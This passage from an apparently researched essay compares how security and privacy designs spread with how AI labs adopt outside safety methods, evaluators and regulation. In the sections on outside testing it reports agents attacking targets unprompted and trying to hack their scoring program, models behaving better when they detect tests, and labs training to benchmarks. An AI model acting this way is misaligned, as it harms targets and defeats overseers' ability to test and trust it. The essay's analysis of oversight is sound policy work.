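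Divvi Up and DP-3T count against this explanation. Being able to adopt a design alone removes an obstacle, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt it. Any software maker can start using Divvi Up now, because ISRG will run the second server, but few have. DP-3T's idea spread even though it needed two rival companies to work together, health authorities to build apps and millions of people to turn them on.

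Engineers who reviewed the record at a 2019 workshop came to much the same view. In *Report from the IAB Workshop on Design Expectations vs. Deployment Reality*, Arkko and Hardie (2021) write that deployments tend to fail when organisations depend on one another and early adopters gain no major advantage. They also warn against expecting people to deploy something because its virtues are obvious.

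### Champions and default settings

Messenger, where Alec Muffett insisted on using WhatsApp's code, is the clearest case of a champion inside the company. WhatsApp also had champions in its co-founders, Brian Acton, whom Marlinspike credited, and Jan Koum. Tom's Hardware's *Whatsapp Adopts 'Signal' Protocol For Complete End-To-End Encryption* suggests that Koum could add encryption under Facebook's ownership probably because he cared so much about private communication.

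Many sites adopted Let's Encrypt without a champion because their hosting companies installed it for them. The evidence that champions matter is also biased, because an engineer who lost the same argument at another company would have had much less reason to write about it.

Even a company's public commitment can lapse. EFF quotes a 2022 paper in which Meta said it was working to encrypt Messenger and Instagram messages by default. Meta made encryption the default on Messenger the following year but never did so on Instagram.

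The fourth explanation is default settings, and the best evidence for it is the contrast between WhatsApp's default encryption and Instagram's optional encryption, which was abandoned. Trammell (2019), in *Optional Security Is Not An Option*, reviewed attempts to add optional security to several parts of the internet and found that these protocols were hard to deploy.

Microsoft's decision to turn on Do Not Track by default in Internet Explorer 10 is the strongest counterexample, because the setting had no effect unless advertisers chose to act on it. Defaults are also partly a result of adoption, since a company has to accept a design before it will turn it on for everyone. They therefore explain how widely a design spreads better than why a company adopts it.

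### Gatekeepers and law

GPC is the strongest evidence for the fifth explanation, because it has the legal force that the nearly identical Do Not Track lacked. Inspect is evidence against that explanation, because Apollo and METR switched to it from their own working software even though no law or gatekeeper required them to.

A gatekeeper's support matters most when it can shut out those who refuse to comply. Browser makers supported Do Not Track, but browsers kept working normally for advertisers who ignored the header, and the standard failed. Browser makers later got certificate authorities to accept much shorter certificate lifetimes. A browser can reject a certificate that breaks the rules, and the authority that issued it then loses customers.

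A gatekeeper can also hold a design back. Registries for several country domains, including .ch and .cz, successfully use software that automates DNSSEC. But APNIC reported in February 2026 that .com, which has 42% of the world's domains, could not use this automation until ICANN, the organisation that oversees domain names, approved it.

### A maintainer with money

ISRG provides the best evidence both for and against the last explanation, that a design needs a funded maintainer. Its Let's Encrypt service would stop working without the staff who run it, and sponsors have paid for those staff for more than ten years. ISRG's Divvi Up also received grants, but it stalled. Because the same nonprofit ran both, competence or reputation is unlikely to explain the difference.

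A service or a large piece of software seems to need a funded maintainer, though having one does not create demand. Apollo switched to Inspect partly because Inspect's developers answered questions within hours. The Open Technology Fund, a grant-maker, supported Open Whisper Systems, which helped WhatsApp install the Signal protocol. Inoculation prompting needed no maintainer because it is only a sentence in the training data.

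Of the six explanations, benefit to the adopter fits the most cases, as long as adopters can get it without waiting for others. When the benefit goes mainly to someone else, a design has needed legal force or a powerful gatekeeper, or has lost the parts that adopters found most burdensome. Champions and defaults had more influence on the quality of what users got, as at Messenger.

### What adopters dropped, and who could tell

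WEP met Thaler and Aboba's conditions for spreading but protected people poorly, so the number of adopters is a poor measure of whether a safety design still works. When companies weakened a design, they mostly kept the technical core and dropped the parts that would have constrained them. WhatsApp kept the encryption, Apple and Google kept the matching on people's phones, and AI labs kept the idea of capability thresholds.

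A design can be weakened in small ways that are easy to miss. When WhatsApp finished adopting the protocol in 2016, users had to opt in to alerts about changes to a contact's security code, according to Marlinspike's announcement (posted as moxie0). Without an alert, few people would notice if a malicious server had replaced the contact's key with its own.

How easily outsiders can detect a loss varies a great deal:

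| Design | What outsiders can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Signal Protocol in WhatsApp | Settings, backups and the privacy policy | What the servers actually record |
| GPC | Whether a site records the opt-out | Whether it has stopped selling the data |
| DP-3T | The published Apple-Google specification | Whether the closed code follows it |
| METR's policy template | Every published change to a lab's policy | Whether the lab has honestly applied its thresholds |
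| Inoculation prompting | What the lab chooses to disclose | How the lab uses it in training |

Detecting a loss is only useful if someone can object to it, and the most obvious way to do that is through a licence. Open Whisper Systems was in a strong position because large companies paid it for separate licences. It could have tried to make those licences conditional on how a company handled metadata, but there is no public sign that it did. Its known licensing dispute was with Wire, a small competitor. A strict condition might have driven WhatsApp away. Thaler and Aboba found that industry often prefers a technology without legal restrictions, even if it is technically inferior. Inspect, by contrast, has an MIT licence, which lets a lab change anything.

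A trademark could let builders reserve a name for versions that keep the essential properties, though none of the eight cases is a clear example. The trademark would work only if adopters wanted the name, and most of WhatsApp's users had probably never heard of the Signal Protocol.

Certification has worked better when the certifier had power of its own. Browser makers, for example, can stop trusting a certificate authority that breaks the rules. Colorado certifies opt-out signals by listing them on a register, and businesses there must obey any signal listed.

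Public tests can lead companies to fix accidental failures even without a penalty. Raptive, for example, fixed its faulty GPC code after researchers reported it. A company that ignored the signal on purpose would need a stronger reason to change.

The builders with the most control ran part of the system themselves, as ISRG does with Let's Encrypt and Divvi Up. This control lasts only while adopters need the service and someone pays for it, and a large enough adopter can avoid it by building its own version, as Apple and Google did.

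### Too few cases to rank the explanations

These eight cases can't show how much each of the six factors contributed. Each factor can be present or absent, which gives 64 combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. Several factors also tend to occur together. For example, a company that gains from a design is more likely to have someone who champions it and to turn it on by default.

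The cases are not independent either. ISRG built two of the designs, Snowden's disclosures helped at least two, and Anthropic is prominent in all three AI cases. Classifying some of the outcomes also takes judgement. For example, someone who cared only about message content might say that WhatsApp did not dilute the design at all.

Some of these designs may also be too new to judge. Thaler and Aboba suggest waiting five to ten years before deciding that an average protocol has failed. Do Not Track has had that long, but Divvi Up's stall may be temporary, since its finished service got its first user only in 2023. All three AI designs are younger than five years, so their successes and failures are both provisional.

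Thaler and Aboba's conclusions have a similar weakness, because the two chose their eight cases to illustrate the factors they thought important. Experts also disagree about cases with a much longer history. The engineers at the 2019 workshop asked why web certificates had spread so much further than DNSSEC. They considered the certificates' commercial head start and the number of parties DNSSEC depends on, but could not rule out "some other reason".

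## How AI labs differ from earlier adopters, and what law could change

The designers of the Signal Protocol could test their code on ordinary phones, and anyone with a server could try Let's Encrypt. People who build alignment tools often can't get the models those tools are meant for, because they don't have the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the computing power to train a large model themselves. The security and privacy cases may therefore be a poor guide to what AI labs will adopt.

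### Building for models that outsiders can't open

A training method that works on a small public model may fail on a lab's newest one. Africa and Holmes tested their invented word on three models that anyone can download, and it worked far better on OLMo than on Gemma. A lab that wanted to use the word would first have to pay to repeat the experiments on its own model, because the builders could not supply that evidence, and this expense hinders adoption.

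Outside testers have a similar problem. Until recently, they often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before anyone else sees it. Much of the danger depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine by questioning the model. And models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

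Apollo's main example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets without being asked to and tried to hack the program that scored them. According to Apollo, testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* calls for "white-box" access, which lets testers examine a model's internals as well as its answers, because models can behave better when they recognise a test. The case for checking models during training is less certain. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* acknowledges that it depends on whether scheming is much easier to detect during training than in the finished model.

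Access for outside evaluators improved in 2026. In September, Anthropic promised them permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Besides METR, Anthropic now works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it has held early talks with Hugging Face.

All this access is for checking a lab's work. It lets an evaluator based at Anthropic test whether a safeguard holds, but it gives researchers elsewhere no right to try a promising training method on Claude.

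### Practices that outsiders can't see

Researchers measured compliance with Global Privacy Control (GPC) by visiting thousands of websites, but nobody can check a lab's training process that way. Anthropic publishes reports hundreds of pages long, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in a September 2026 essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball, who grades companies on their disclosures, highlighted the remark.

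A long report can still support its conclusions poorly. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated AI research and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the wording and coarseness of its questions, and noted that its own earlier research had found respondents to such surveys to be poorly calibrated.

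Seeing more evidence does not always let outsiders reach a firm conclusion. METR reported that when it assessed Anthropic again in the autumn, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to conclude from it.

Secrecy at AI labs makes it harder for outside groups to get their training methods adopted. They can't find out what a lab already does or where it is struggling, so they may solve a problem the lab doesn't have. But secrecy helps outside evaluators, because a lab that can't publish its evidence needs someone else to vouch for it.

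### Few companies and frequent new models

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, counts "roughly five frontier labs". A tool's builders could talk to people at all of them, whereas Let's Encrypt had to reach millions of site owners. One lab's decision can also affect very many users, as WhatsApp's did.

The small number of labs also gives each one a lot of power over the builders. If one of five labs refuses a tool, the builders lose a fifth of their possible adopters, and they may need that lab's goodwill for their next project. With so few labs, there may also be no intermediaries like the hosting companies that installed Let's Encrypt for their customers. On balance, having few labs helps a tool if at least one of them wants it and hinders it otherwise.

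Labs also replace their models within months, and the pace is rising. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as it did last year. This makes work harder for people who build tests. METR assessed four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from 16 February to 16 March 2026 but published the report in May, after the companies had had two more months to improve their models.

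AI labs replace their models often, which mostly helps new training methods get adopted. Each new model gives a lab a chance to try something different, which is partly why Anthropic could adopt inoculation prompting so quickly. DANE's designers, by contrast, waited years for browser makers who had little reason to change.

### Safety methods that make a better product

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives three reasons for a company to do safety research. The research may make the product more useful, protect the company's reputation, or help it comply with regulation. The paper illustrates the first reason with training on human feedback, which began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful.

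Their count of papers fits this. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024:

| Area of research | Share of the papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 39% |
| Understanding models' internal workings | 24% |
| Making models reliable in unusual situations | 13% |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 11% |
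| Demonstrating deception or similar behaviour in simple models | 1% |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0% |
| Containing a model that may be misaligned | 0% |

The count leaves out unpublished work, which may be considerable, since companies have commercial reasons to keep useful methods to themselves.

It is therefore easy to get labs to adopt a method that improves their product, but they also have strong reason to invent it themselves. Outsiders can make more difference by working on methods that offer labs little benefit, but labs are least likely to adopt those.

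Making models more useful can also speed up the race that worries many safety researchers. Someone who measures success only by adoption would overlook this risk.

### Would the labs get there anyway?

People who want to work on AI safety have to decide whether to join a lab or stay outside. The first argument for joining is that a lab's staff know which methods it has tried and which ones failed, can experiment on the newest models, and may have permission to put a method into use. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry body, argues more mildly that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their own systems so well.

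The labs' advantage may also be growing. If AI systems do more of the research, people with the best models and the most computing power will get more done, and by the time an outside group has built something, a lab may already have a better version. On this view, people in outside groups should take jobs at the labs.

But access doesn't determine what a lab works on. Delaney and colleagues identified three areas where they expected labs' incentives to stay weak: simple demonstrations of misbehaviour, risks from interacting AI systems, and systems built to be safe from the start. They thought progress in these areas might be slow without money or effort from governments, charities or universities.

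Their forecast has a mixed record so far. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of how a model that learns to cheat can come to misbehave more widely, the kind of demonstration they had expected labs to neglect. Labs can evidently take up a neglected area once it seems urgent or bears on their own training. But one study doesn't show that labs would have done this without years of outside work on the subject.

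The case for staying outside the labs rests on credibility as well as ideas. An employee who says a model is safe has a salary and often shares at stake. Colleagues who work long hours on the same project can also talk themselves into believing something a stranger would question. METR's criticism of the February report is good evidence here, because Anthropic's staff had more information than METR and still published an argument METR found inadequate. Outside groups can also offer the same work to every lab, whereas competitors may hesitate to adopt one another's.

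Defenders of in-house work can answer that this independence is often limited. Outside evaluators depend on labs for access, and some also for money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in such work. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is a consulting firm that helps businesses deploy AI, and with a partnership of this size, it will have to work hard to persuade people that it is willing to displease Anthropic.

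The two sides are partly arguing about different jobs. Labs have large advantages in inventing and refining training methods, and outsiders do best there with ideas that need few resources or subjects that labs ignore. When the job is judging whether a lab's safety claims are true, the lab's better access can't make up for its stake in the answer.

### Could outside tools help reckless labs?

A more worrying objection is that outsiders might succeed and make matters worse. The argument has four steps:

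1. Safety measures slow a lab down. Tests use computing power and time, and a model that fails may need retraining.
2. Without a law, cautious labs adopt more of these measures than reckless ones do.
3. A lab that gets ahead tends to stay ahead, because it attracts more investment and can use its better models to develop the next ones.
4. Each costly safety measure that outsiders publish therefore makes it more likely that a reckless lab will lead.

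If this argument is right, the world could be worse off with excellent safety research and no regulation than with less research. People who accept it usually conclude that more money should go to policy work. The argument's third step has become more plausible as AI does more of the work of building AI, because a short delay now sets a lab back further.

The first step of the argument applies only to measures such as delays, long tests and refusals to sell a product. It doesn't apply to adding a sentence to a training example, or to using human feedback to make a chatbot more pleasant to use. Outsiders who worry about uneven adoption could concentrate on methods that take little time or money.

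Amodei disputes the second step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

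This mechanism is plausible, since labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But the evidence is one chief executive's recollection, and he names no practice that spread this way. He also says the effect is strongest when the careful company is in the lead, which gives a careful company a reason to race. And METR's experience with scaling policies suggests that a rival can satisfy a job candidate by publishing a policy.

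The objection is strongest for the measures that would require the biggest sacrifice from a lab, above all a promise to stop. Anthropic gave much the same reason when it weakened its own promise in February 2026. A free tool can't remove that sacrifice, but a law that binds every lab can reduce the disadvantage of making it.

### The EU's code of practice

GPC went from a voluntary signal to an obligation because officials told businesses to obey it. The closest equivalent for AI testing is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code voluntary but also a "minimum standard of practice" that might influence norms elsewhere. The Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide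 the most advanced models.

Under that chapter, companies will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". They may use something less advanced only if it lets them conclusively rule out the risk. This is very close to what Pallas and colleagues wanted from data protection law. If an outside group published a test that was plainly better than the labs' own, a company that had signed the code would struggle to justify using the weaker one.

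The code names types of method but no particular tool. A wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists the methods as benchmarks, red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and human uplift studies (measuring how much a model helps people do something dangerous). Someone still has to decide which benchmark counts as the state of the art, so builders who want theirs to count need to convince the Commission or enough of the field.

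The code is firmer about who tests the models. Appendix 3.5 requires companies to use independent external evaluators. A company can claim an exemption if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to another whose safety has already been established. The exemption is sensible for minor updates, but it gives companies a reason to describe new models that way.

Before 2 August 2026, the European Commission could do little to a company that did not comply. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

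### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework describing how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices" and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require them to hire outside testers.

New York's RAISE Act is similar in this respect. Anthropic says its June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, goes further than both states' laws because it would require regular risk reports and regular independent evaluation. Under the proposal, "at least one qualified independent evaluator" would publish a review of each developer's tests and reports. Neither state law names a tool. The phrase about best practices could still help builders a little, because once most labs used a test, the last lab without it would find it awkward to leave it out of its framework.

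In July 2026, House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would add requirements for audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thinks it could become the country's first comprehensive system for overseeing frontier AI. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills, including one that included outside audits, had reached the House floor.

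*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a different draft that Senate negotiators were working on. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. On balance, that could leave outside groups worse off. GPC gained legal force in California first and then in other states, and outside groups could not follow that route if a federal law replaced state rules with vaguer ones.

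In November, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly the access of an employee. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had already pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but under a pledge each company chooses its own reviewers and decides what they see.

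Congress may not act on any of this soon. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more eager to regulate, but they may face resistance from President Trump.

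### What a law would need from outside groups

A legal duty to test models would achieve little without people and software to do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology made this point about a plan for mandatory federal tests before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would run the tests, but it could not block a model, and a company could release one anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Open software such as Inspect could help by letting a small agency test more models before the deadline. The institute also suggested that, because there are so few labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

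Evaluators inside labs have even fewer established practices to follow. Anthropic admits that there are no standards for what they should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

This gap is a good opportunity for a procedure that serves as a reference implementation. METR already wrote part of such a procedure in its November assessment, which discloses Anthropic's redactions and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. With little rewriting, a legislator could require the same disclosure from every evaluator. This would place almost no burden on a lab unless the lab had removed something important.

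Writing a particular test into law would be riskier. Colorado can keep GPC on its official register for years because the signal keeps working. A test of AI models can become too easy within months, and a lab that had to keep running it would have an easy way to look safe. The EU's reference to the state of the art avoids this problem but makes it less clear what a company has to do.

### Scores that need nobody's permission

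Outsiders can also put pressure on labs without a law. Anyone who can buy access to a released model can test it and publish the result, even if the company would never invite an evaluator in. A public ranking can influence developers, as Hugging Face's leaderboard did, and it gives customers and journalists a number to ask about.

But people who test a model this way have to wait until it is on sale, so they can't examine the early versions that worry Apollo. A lab could also train its models to do well on the tests behind a ranking without making them behave better elsewhere.
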